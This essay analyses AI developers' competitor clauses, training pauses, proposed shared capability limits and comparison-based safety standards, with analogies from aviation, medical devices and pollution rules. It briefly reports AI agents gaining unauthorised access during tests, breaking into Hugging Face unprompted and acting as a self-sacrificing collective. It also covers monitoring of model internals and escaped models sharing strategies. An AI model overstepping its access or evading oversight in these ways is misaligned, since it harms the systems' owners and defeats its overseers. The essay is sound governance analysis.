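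The threshold seems to have mattered, but nobody has seen its effect tested apart from other influences. A better test would be a model that crosses a threshold in an otherwise uneventful year, when a competitor is about to release something similar. In the June episode, which comes closest, OpenAI tightened controls rather than give up a release.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic changed course within a month of saying that it did not need to pause. In September 2026 its chief executive, Amodei, called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026).

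On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. Amodei added that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay gives up half of a three-month lead.

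Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains any model that "advances the frontier" before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself without human guidance.

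At face value, Anthropic set itself a higher absolute standard and waited until it could meet it. Its current policy does not clearly require such a delay in a close race, so the company did more than it had promised. The delay also contradicts the simplest version of the incident theory, although Anthropic's own models had gained unauthorised access to systems during tests that summer, and support for new restrictions was building in Washington.

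Amodei describes the new standard only as "higher". Without a published definition, outsiders cannot tell when Anthropic has met the standard, or whether the company would keep waiting if a competitor pulled ahead. Amodei writes that Anthropic would further postpone training if needed, but also that stopping or pausing AI development as a whole is "both infeasible and undesirable".

### Proposals for shared limits

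If delaying means falling behind competitors that carry on, developers can try to agree that everyone will delay at the same point. OpenAI called for common measurements and international standards in September, and its leaders made a more specific proposal in November.

Pachocki suggested that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. Developers would promise not to go past a limit until they understood what their models were doing and had better tools for monitoring them. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply.

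Eight days later Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI took up the idea in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They also want developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. They argue that shared rules are needed so that cautious developers do not fall behind. Constantin notes that they don't say where the first limit would be, who would check that developers keep to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't.

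On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own curve for pretraining loss, which is closely related to perplexity, and gave three reasons why loss alone makes a poor limit. Loss doesn't measure any of what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Developers can change the loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. And a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

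The first problem is easy to see in figures that show loss alongside AECI, an index of overall capability. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary by oaoage, reproduces these figures.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

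A limit set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss with its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast the curves fall but not the loss values themselves. Companies would need to measure loss the same way before they could share a limit.

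Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also plans to share data with OpenAI and others. These steps would show how fast developers are moving, but they do not include a threshold at which any developer would have to stop.

All of these proposals would put a fixed ceiling on capability. Under these proposals, each developer would lose less by stopping if the others also held back, whereas a competitor clause lets a developer continue if its rivals are careless. Altman has said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, but OpenAI's competitor clause still lets it do so.

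It would be difficult to check whether developers were keeping to a shared limit, because they keep secrets from one another. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, extensive access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. But under a shared limit, each developer would have to rely on an evaluator's conclusions about its competitors without seeing much of the evidence.

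### Have developers copied each other's safeguards?

There seems to be no public case of a developer using its competitor clause to lower a safeguard. Anthropic removed its clause in February 2026, apparently without having used it. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it announced none in its statements about the 2026 pauses. Comparisons with competitors may still have weakened safeguards, because OpenAI's ordinary review requires no announcement and the shorter tests of 2025 did not require a clause.

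There are some signs of copying in the other direction. After OpenAI published its loss curve, Kaplan published Anthropic's "in kind", though this was a disclosure rather than a safeguard. A more substantial case is embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic, but a White House accord had also recommended similar steps, so government pressure could explain the decision.

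Restricted releases are harder to interpret, because two companies facing the same danger can adopt the same safeguard independently. By August both companies were giving some models to selected partners first, and Fortune (2026) links OpenAI's decision to limit Astra to the July incident.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a mechanism for what he calls a "Race to the Top". When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers, but Amodei is a chief executive describing his own company's influence, and a company can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

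Amodei acknowledges that the strategy works best for the leading company and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages others to join the race to superintelligence as well as the race to better safety. If the "top" of the safety race is still "woefully inadequate", as Mowshowitz believes, the safety gains don't make up for a faster race to superintelligence.

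The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gives some support to the premise that a company can lead its competitors on safety and still fall short of an absolute standard. In the winter 2025 edition, Anthropic came first of eight companies with a C+, so that grade was enough for a company that only wanted to stay ahead of the other seven. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of far more capable systems. The grades are a panel's judgement, which some readers may find too strict, and they predate the pauses of 2026.

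Most of the risk limits that the Future of Life Institute recorded for that edition are described in words rather than numbers. Three of the eight companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, had no public safety framework. xAI set numerical limits, including a requirement that its models be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. This is an absolute standard, but a model that lied in 49 percent of the test cases would meet it.

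## Does total risk stay the same when a developer matches a competitor's weaker safeguards?

Total risk usually rises when a developer lowers its safeguards to a competitor's level. It stays about the same mainly for deliberate misuse, and only if nearly everyone the developer would have stopped could do the same damage with the competitor's model. The risks of accidents and of people losing control of an AI system mostly add up across developers. A better argument for keeping pace with careless competitors is that falling behind would leave the least careful company in front.

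### The case for matching

Suppose developers A and B each have a model that can help carry out a cyberattack, but only A blocks requests for that help. An attacker whom A turns away can go to B, so A's safeguard prevents few attacks. OpenAI reasons this way in its competitor clause, writing that a competitor's unprotected model could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards".

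The harm that A's safeguard prevents in a year is N × b × (1 − s) × h, where N is the number of attackers who would succeed with A's help, b is the share of them whom the safeguard stops, s is the share of those stopped who do equally well elsewhere, and h is the average harm from an attack. In an invented example, N is 1,000, b is 90 percent, and h is $50,000. The safeguard then prevents $45 million of harm if none of the attackers it stops finds an equally good substitute, and $900,000 if 98 percent of them do.

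Safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring also cost money, and filters that block attackers turn away some honest users. If A spends $5 million a year to prevent $900,000 of harm, it could probably do more good spending that money on safety research. Biologists sometimes reason like this. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, one more may add relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under much stricter oversight than AI developers do.

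A may also lose customers to B if its safeguards make its product slower or more expensive. No developer gives this as a reason in its framework, though Williams and colleagues think it may be one. They add that strict safeguards can help a company commercially by attracting customers and staff, preparing it for regulation and protecting its reputation after an incident.

The formula has an awkward consequence. Once A has dropped its safeguard, B can do the same calculation and find that adding one would achieve little, because attackers could now go to A. Each safeguard is nearly worthless alone, yet the two together would prevent most of the $45 million in harm. (Courts in some places reject this defence when several parties each did enough to cause a harm.)

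### What a developer has to know about its competitor

To rely on this argument, A has to judge how capable B's model is, how good B's safeguards are, and what would happen to total risk if A lowered its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues argue that each of these is very hard to judge, and that developers do not explain in their frameworks how they would judge them.

Developers struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it was not yet sure the model needed them. For a competitor's model, a developer mostly has to rely on published results, which may be incomplete, come from different tests or exaggerate what the model can do. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share data such as loss curves, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that the world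 "can't see what's going on inside AI labs". Joint testing would help, and OpenAI and Anthropic have done some.

Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. A can send B's model dangerous requests and count the refusals, but refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI, for example, also runs detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and automated investigators that examine whatever the detectors flag. Staff who receive the most serious alerts are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. A competitor that looked only at the model's answers would underestimate OpenAI's protection. Williams and colleagues also doubt that developers can measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone compare them with someone else's.

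Even with perfect information about B, A would have to decide how large a rise in total risk it is willing to call small, then work out which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, before reaching that limit.

If A has an 80 percent chance of getting each of the three judgements right, and the errors are independent, it gets all of them right only 51 percent of the time. A is also probably more likely to overrate B's model and underrate B's safeguards than the reverse, because both errors make it look harmless for A to save money. GovAI similarly said in 2026 that relying on Anthropic's former clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.

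### Misuse

Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk of misuse to stay the same: attackers know about the competitor's weaker model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models. They doubt that the first two conditions always hold and think the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker may choose the best-known model rather than the most dangerous one. Someone used to a chatbot in a browser may lack the hardware or skill to run an open-weights model.

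Suppose 1,000 people want help with a serious attack. Developer B helps half of those who ask it. Developer A now helps 1 percent, but would help half if it weakened its safeguards to match B's.

| What the attackers do (invented figures) | Successes with A's present safeguards | Successes if A matches B | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 use only B, 20 use only A | 490 | 500 | 2% |
| 600 use only B, 400 use only A | 304 | 500 | 64% |
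| All 1,000 try both, with independent results | 505 | 750 | 49% |

A's decision to match B's weaker safeguards hardly changes the number of successful attacks if nearly all the attackers use B, but it adds almost 200 if 400 attackers use only A. If everyone tries both models, matching gives each attacker a second good chance, unless the people who fail with B always fail with A too.

Attackers can also divide a job between models. Williams and colleagues cite Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, who argued in 2024 that people can misuse combinations of models that are each safe on their own.

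OpenAI has promised to announce any use of its clause. To show that its safeguards were still better than the competitor's, it would have to share evidence that the competitor's were weak, and attackers could learn from it which model to target. More attackers would then know about the competitor's model, as the argument for matching requires, but the announcement would have increased that model's misuse.

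A safeguard that only delays attacks can also be worth having. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI may give defenders an advantage. OpenAI wants defenders to use this period to find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. If a safeguard postpones some attacks by six months, defenders will have repaired some of the targets by then. This is an especially good reason to keep safeguards in place before a competitor has released anything, but Anthropic's former clause allowed lowering them even then.

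The argument for matching is strongest when the competitor's model is an open-weights model that is equally capable, well known and easy to run. Nobody can recall such a model once people have downloaded it. A developer gains little by spending heavily to protect its own model from thieves who can get an equally useful one for free. According to Williams and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit this comparison for security measures. They find it less clear whether developers may use it to weaken other safeguards.

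### Accidents

The argument about attackers switching models does not apply to accidents, because the people harmed are not looking for the least safe model. Suppose developer A has 100 million users and its model causes one serious harm per million users, such as an injury from bad medical advice. Developer B has 20 million users and its model causes five per million. Each model causes 100 harms, for a total of 200. If A weakens its safeguards and its rate rises to B's, its model causes 500 harms and the total rises to 600.

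OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor would barely reduce total harm. If A stopped at 4.9 harms per million, the total would still be 590.

A could reply that strict safeguards annoy its users and drive them to B. If 10 million users switched, the total would be 240, which is worse than 200 but much better than 600. All 100 million would have to switch before strict safeguards led to as much harm as matching B.

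Williams and colleagues say that some harms are likely to grow with the number of users, such as bad health advice, help with suicide attempts and "AI psychosis". These everyday harms mostly fall outside the competitor clauses, which concern catastrophes. They are therefore a reason against matching weaker safeguards as a general policy, but not against what OpenAI's clause permits.

But some accidents could be large enough to fall under the clauses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without being instructed to, and Amodei worried in September 2026 that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Every company that runs such agents without good isolation adds its own chance of an accident, even if its competitors are already careless.

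### Loss of control

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its developer did not intend and people cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues point out that if one model has a 1 percent chance of causing this, a second such model could double the risk. If n models each have an independent chance p of causing loss of control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent, the chance is 1.99 percent for two models and 9.6 percent for ten.

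The failures may not be independent, since developers use similar data and training methods. The next table shows how the total changes if some or all of each model's 1 percent risk comes from a flaw that every model shares.

| Source of each model's 1% risk | One model | Two models | Ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate flaws | 1% | 1.99% | 9.6% |
| Half from a shared flaw | 1% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
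| All from a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Adding more models leaves the chance of a failure unchanged only if they share every flaw. Even then, the damage could be greater because all the models would fail together.

A developer deciding whether to match a competitor's weaker safeguards has to compare its own risk under each choice. If competitor B's model has a 1 percent chance of failing and developer A's safeguards keep its own model's chance at 0.1 percent, the chance that at least one fails is about 1.1 percent, assuming the failures are independent. If A matches B, that chance rises to 1.99 percent.

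Williams and colleagues suggest that escaped models might also amplify each other's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and strategies. Suppose each of two models has a 1 percent chance of failing on its own, and a failure in either has an even chance of spreading to the other. The chance of at least one failure stays at 1.99 percent, but the chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100. The Hugging Face incident makes this more plausible, since Amodei describes the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" that sacrificed themselves for the group. But those agents all belonged to one developer, and it is unclear whether models from competing developers would cooperate.

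### Could a pause make the world less safe?

The argument behind Anthropic's 2026 policy is that if a careful developer pauses alone, careless ones set the pace of development and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. This argument does not depend on attackers switching models.

Many people share this worry. US developers and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead in AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Fortune (2026) cites experts who say that no company can credibly slow down on its own. GovAI researchers, who had criticised competitor clauses in 2025, agreed in 2026 that the collective action problem behind Anthropic's new policy is real.

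Whether a pause raises the risk of catastrophe depends partly on whether the first dangerous model matters more than later ones. Suppose developer A is ahead of developer B, and A's model has a 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if A proceeds now, or 0.5 percent if A pauses to improve its safeguards. B's model would have a 5 percent chance. If only the first dangerous model matters, perhaps because its owner can control what everyone else does, pausing lowers the expected risk only if B has less than a one in three chance of overtaking A. If B has an even chance, pausing raises the expected risk from 2 percent to 2.75 percent.

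But B may build its model anyway, with each model adding an independent risk. Then the total risk is 6.9 percent if A proceeds and 5.5 percent if it pauses, so pausing lowers the risk even if B builds its model first. Anthropic's argument therefore depends on a careful leader making other developers' models less dangerous. Amodei thinks this is possible, because other companies can adopt published safety methods and well-built AI can help defend against carelessly built AI.

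How much safety research suffers depends on how far behind a developer falls. Amodei compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight. This is a reason to stay fairly close to the frontier, but it also means that a developer that stopped today would still have a great deal to study. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, though he is talking about a coordinated slowdown.

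Most safeguards don't require a long pause. OpenAI's monitoring adds a substantial overhead of roughly 20 percent, but a company can still compete with that overhead, and OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 did not stop it from releasing a new Astra model that November. The danger of letting careless developers lead is a reason not to wait years for safeguards that nobody can build yet, but it is a much weaker reason to drop safeguards that already work.

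Any developer can also convince itself that its competitors are the careless ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and questions whether the industry should police itself. This doesn't refute the argument, but a company that profits from its lead is a poor judge of whether that lead makes the world safer.

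A pause might also change what competitors do. GovAI argues that it would credibly signal danger and could prompt action on the collective problem, while a report in which the developer admits to unacceptable risk and justifies deployment anyway would not have the same effect. But competitors might just use the time to catch up.

Axios calls the developers' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by going ahead whatever the others do. Anthropic described its own position differently in a June 2026 statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation. It expected to slow down or pause if others at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". In a true prisoner's dilemma, it would go ahead even then. If Anthropic means this and its competitors would do the same, the main thing they lack is proof that the others have stopped. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports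 that OpenAI argued that same week that democratic governments should set the rules, rather than companies acting alone.

### Evidence that could settle the question

For misuse, the most important number is the share of blocked attackers who succeed elsewhere. Developers could estimate it by sharing information about the accounts they ban and checking whether the same people turn up on other services. The estimate would be too low because it would miss anyone who switched to an open-weights model on their own computer.

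For loss of control, researchers would need to know how often models from different developers fail in the same situations. They could give the models the same alignment tests and compare the failures. Shared failures would suggest that one more careless developer adds less risk than a calculation assuming independent failures implies, though common mistakes in a test may be a poor guide to rare catastrophes.

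Anthropic's argument about the lead depends on how long a safeguard would delay a developer, how far behind the careless competitors are, and whether they would slow down too. A six-week delay like Anthropic's would put a developer with a one-month lead behind its competitors.

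## Do standards set by comparison fall over time, or rise?

Standards set by comparison tend to fall when each product is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, or when the baseline is the least careful competitor, and they tend to rise when a regulator uses the best performers as the baseline. AI developers' competitor clauses are more like the standards that tend to fall.

### Four possible comparisons

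Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users, and their models cause 2, 4, 6, 8 and 20 serious harms per million users. A rule requires each developer's rate of harm to be no higher than some comparison rate.

| Comparison | Limit today | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Worst competitor | 20 | Everyone may slip to 20, and the limit rises if the worst developer gets worse |
| Average of all five | 8 | The limit falls if careful developers stay where they are, but not if they relax |
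| Best competitor | 2 | Four developers must improve, and the limit falls again if anyone beats 2 |
| Own last product | 2, 4, 6, 8 or 20 | Nobody may get worse, but the worst developer can stay at 20 |

With the average as the limit, the worst developer has to cut its harm from 20 to 8. If the others stay where they are, the average falls to 5.6, and the limit falls with it. But if the three safest developers relax to 8, all five end up at 8, and total harm is the same as before the rule.

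Even when a developer requires each new model to be at least as safe as its last one, small declines are hard to rule out, because testers can't reliably distinguish a model that causes 20 harms per million from one that causes 21. OpenAI's comparison of Astra with its predecessor, however, showed a large improvement.

### How small steps add up

If each release is allowed to be 5 percent riskier than the last, the permitted risk after n releases is 1.05ⁿ times the original level. It is 28 percent higher after five releases, 63 percent higher after ten, and just over double after fifteen, even if nobody's sense of what is normal has changed. If each release were instead compared with a fixed baseline, the same tolerance would limit the total increase to 5 percent.

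How fast risk grows depends on how many releases a year are in the chain of comparisons. A developer that releases three models a year, and compares each with its own last one, would take fifteen releases, or five years, to double its risk. If five such developers take turns, each comparing its new model with the riskiest one on the market, they make fifteen releases in one year.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". Williams and colleagues call it a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which each developer reasonably judges its own contribution to risk small while nobody tracks the total. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk. It especially criticizes developers that would justify each open-weights release by comparing it with their previous one.

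Such comparisons are still common advice. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends evaluating open-weights models against existing tools and proprietary models. It warns that a comparison at release does not establish how much harm the model could cause later, and recommends that developers test again after any material change.

The calculation assumes that developers use the full 5 percent every time. If releases alternated between 5 percent riskier and 5 percent safer, the risk would hardly change. Risk drifts only under steady pressure in one direction, such as pressure to cut costs. In AI, risk may also rise when safeguards stay the same, because each generation of models can do more.

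Percentages can also hide how much harm a rule permits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks, and recommends stating the increase in absolute terms. This helps, but does not stop the drift. If there are 100 deaths a year at the start and each release may add five, the total can double by the twentieth release, compared with the fifteenth if each release may add 5 percent, and it can keep growing.

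Marginal risk can also shrink as the world becomes more dangerous. In an example from the discussion of the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs*, three developers are each independently 80 percent likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 96 percent with two of them and 99.2 percent with all three, so the third adds only 3.2 percentage points. If the other two each had a 1 percent chance, the third, still at 80 percent, would add about 78 points. A rule that limits only marginal risk is therefore most lenient when competitors are most dangerous.

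### Races to the bottom

Standards can also fall suddenly. Williams and colleagues describe a race to the bottom in which one developer abandons a safety norm and the others quickly lower their safeguards to stay competitive. A developer might also lower its safeguards before any competitor does. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if developers count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

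OpenAI's promise to stay "more protective" than the other developer would prevent one kind of race, in which developers repeatedly undercut each other's safeguards. Suppose developers A and B both make this promise, and their safeguards stop 99 and 95 of every 100 attacks. A could drop to 96, but B could not then go any lower, because A would still be more protective, so the decline would end there. If each were allowed to go slightly below the other, A could drop to 94, B to 93, and so on without limit.

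But the promise binds only the developers that make it. If a careless third developer has made no promise, A and B can lower their safeguards to its level, unless they conclude that doing so would raise overall risk too much.

The Frontier Model Forum has suggested that developers could commit to standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information to make this workable. Such a commitment could prevent a decline in standards or permit one, depending on whether the baseline is set by the weakest developer, the typical one or the best.

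### When one firm's carelessness discourages another

A firm may skip a precaution because a neighbour's carelessness makes the precaution less valuable. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models this with two airlines deciding whether to screen bags. Screening protects an airline against bombs in bags it checks in itself, but not in bags transferred from the other airline. In 1988, a bomb in a transferred bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. Kunreuther and Heal note that neither Frankfurt nor Heathrow airport had inspected the bag.

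Let p be the chance that an airline without screening loses a plane to one of its own bags, q the chance that it loses one to a bag from a competitor that does not screen, L the loss and c the cost of screening. This example uses p = 0.2, q = 0.2, L = 1,000 and c = 180, which differ slightly from the original figures. Each airline's expected cost is as follows.

| | B screens | B does not screen |
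|---|---|---|
| A screens | A: 180, B: 180 | A: 380, B: 200 |
| A does not screen | A: 200, B: 380 | A: 360, B: 360 |

If B screens, A should too, since screening costs 180 and the expected loss it prevents is pL = 200. If B doesn't screen, A shouldn't either, because screening would then save only pL(1 − q) = 160. Both airlines would be better off if both screened, but if neither does, neither has a reason to start alone.

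This result depends on the assumption that an airline can suffer the loss only once. One time in five, a bag from B destroys A's plane anyway and A gains nothing from screening its own bags, so the benefit of screening falls from 200 to 160. If A could suffer both losses in full, screening would always save 200, and A would screen whatever B did.

Whether the two airlines screen depends on the cost. If screening costs less than 160, each airline screens regardless of what the other does. Between 160 and 200, each screens only if the other does, so they need only coordinate. Between 200 and 360, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither screens even though both would gain if both did. Anthropic's conditional offer to slow down fits the middle range, where each side acts if the other does.

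Computer networks are more vulnerable than airlines, because a bomb destroys one plane but a virus can spread to every machine. With the same figures, protecting one's own computer is worth 160 if the network has one unprotected computer, but only about 27 if it has nine. As the number of unprotected computers grows, the benefit approaches zero.

Small changes can restore the precaution. In the two-airline example, a fine of slightly more than 20 for not screening would make screening worthwhile for A even if B refused. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require screening and let its members refuse bags from airlines that do not comply. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the model to firms that differ from one another and shows when a change by some firms leads the rest to follow.

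The model best fits an AI catastrophe that would ruin every developer at once, such as loss of control, and does not fit everyday accidents, which can recur. A competitor's carelessness also matters much less if it is unlikely to cause such a catastrophe. If q is 1 percent instead of 20 percent, the competitor's risk lowers the benefit of A's precaution only from 200 to 198. A developer that cites a careless competitor as a reason to drop a worthwhile safeguard must either think the competitor very dangerous or have found the safeguard barely worthwhile even without that competitor.

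### A race to be first

A competitor can also weaken safety by making speed more valuable. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a disaster.

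If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams and μ measures how much capability matters compared with taking risks. The enmity e runs from 0, if a team does not mind who wins, to 1, if a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If μ stays at 1 but enmity is 0.5, two teams both choose full safety.

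Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect", in which each team cuts its precautions slightly in response to the others until none gains by cutting further. They also found that if the two teams in the first example know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a team with a small lead has to take more risks to keep it. Developers could therefore increase the risk by sharing data on their models' capabilities, as some have proposed. However, the model assumes that only the first AI matters, that safety precautions always slow a team down and that teams cannot make agreements, though sharing data might help them do so.

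### Medical devices

US medical-device regulation has relied on chains of comparisons for decades. Under the 510(k) procedure, a manufacturer can sell a moderate-risk device if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale, known as the predicate. Since 1990 the law has explicitly allowed the predicate to be a device that itself entered the market by comparison. The Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) explains that many of these chains lead back to devices sold before 1976, whose individual safety and effectiveness nobody has systematically assessed.

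The Institute of Medicine concluded that the procedure could not become an evaluation of safety as long as it tested devices for similarity to earlier ones. Even devices with new technological features rarely failed this test. They accounted for about 15 percent of the moderate- and high-risk applications decided between 2005 and 2007, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of them equivalent. Some of those findings may have been well supported, since the FDA can demand clinical data when a new feature could affect safety.

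The FDA cleared the DePuy ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, without a clinical trial. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's chain of predicates through 95 devices going back more than five decades. Some of the metal-on-metal implants in that chain had already fallen out of use because they failed too often. The manufacturer recalled the ASR XL in 2010 after too many patients needed further surgery.

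Later work suggests the problem is wider. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues studied 510(k) devices that were subject to the FDA's most serious class of recall between 2017 and 2021. Of the devices whose predicates they could identify, 44 percent had at least one predicate that had also been subject to such a recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were about six times as likely to be recalled themselves. Some kinds of device are riskier than others, which could account for part of this, but the comparison evidently does not screen out inherited faults. In 2023 the FDA drafted guidance encouraging manufacturers to avoid predicates with design-related recalls, much as the French rail rule excludes reference systems with a bad record.

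None of this proves that devices as a whole have become less safe. The Institute of Medicine did not believe there was a public-health crisis, and thought long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices. It also found the data on harm after sale too poor to judge by. The main problem with a chain of comparisons may therefore be that after enough of them nobody can say how safe the latest product is, rather than that safety steadily declines.

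### Drug trials

Medical researchers worry about a similar chain, which statisticians call "bio-creep", in non-inferiority trials. These trials test whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. Suppose the standard drug cures 80 patients in 100 and a placebo cures 60. If each new drug is compared with the one before it and is 4 points worse, the fifth will cure 60, the same as the placebo.

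Bio-creep seems to be uncommon. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated series of non-inferiority trials in *Bio-creep in non-inferiority clinical trials* (2010), varying the quality of the new drugs and the choice of comparison drug. Bio-creep was rare unless the comparison drug's effect had changed since the original trials, as could happen with an antibiotic if bacteria have become resistant to it.

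Results from actual trials are also fairly reassuring. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues (2010) combined 170 trials in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials* and found that the new treatments did about as well on average as the standard ones. They could include only published trials, so unpublished failures may be missing.

The main protection is that the trial has to rule out, with high statistical confidence, that the drug is worse by more than the margin, so a measured result within the margin is not enough. A drug that is truly 4 points worse will usually fail a test with a 5-point margin unless the trial is very large. Uncertainty therefore counts against the new product. Under Anthropic's current policy, by contrast, uncertainty about competitors means the company's strictest duties do not apply.

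AI also resembles the exception that Everson-Stewart and Emerson found, because a comparison model's risk can change after its release as people find ways around its safeguards or connect it to new tools. A developer that relies on an old assessment could then be comparing its own model with an outdated estimate of risk.

### Air pollution

The US Clean Air Act uses comparison to raise standards. Since 1990 it has required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set limits on toxic emissions for each category of large industrial source. The limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average achieved by the best-performing 12 percent. If the 12 cleanest plants in a category of 100 average 3 grams of a pollutant per tonne of product, the limit for all 100 can be no higher than 3 grams. New plants must match the best-controlled similar source. The EPA may not relax these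 minimum standards because of cost, but it may consider cost when deciding whether to set stricter limits.

Comparison with the best performers brings weak ones up to a level that others have shown to be achievable. Congress also required the EPA to check whether that level is safe enough, by reviewing the remaining health risk within eight years of setting a limit. If the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk above one in a million, the agency must decide whether a stricter limit is needed to protect the public with "an ample margin of safety". It generally treats a risk of about one in 10,000 as the highest acceptable.

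The EPA must review its technology standards every eight years, but courts have not required it to recalculate the minimum from the best-performing 12 percent of plants each time, so the minimum does not automatically tighten as plants improve. The agency has also missed many of its deadlines.

The difference from medical devices is who chooses the comparison. The FDA runs the 510(k) procedure, but manufacturers choose their own predicates, and can pick any suitable device that is legally on sale. The EPA calculates the minimum from the cleanest plants, so a factory owner cannot choose a dirty one as the comparison.

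### Which way are AI standards moving?

In most safety frameworks, the developer chooses the comparison, as a device manufacturer does. There is some evidence that these frameworks have become looser. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the February and September 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework. The February version listed the evidence the company would use to monitor a model after release, including misuse incidents and further testing. The September version refers only to "post-market monitoring". The vaguer wording makes it harder for outsiders to detect a decline in monitoring, though it does not prove that the company monitors its models less.

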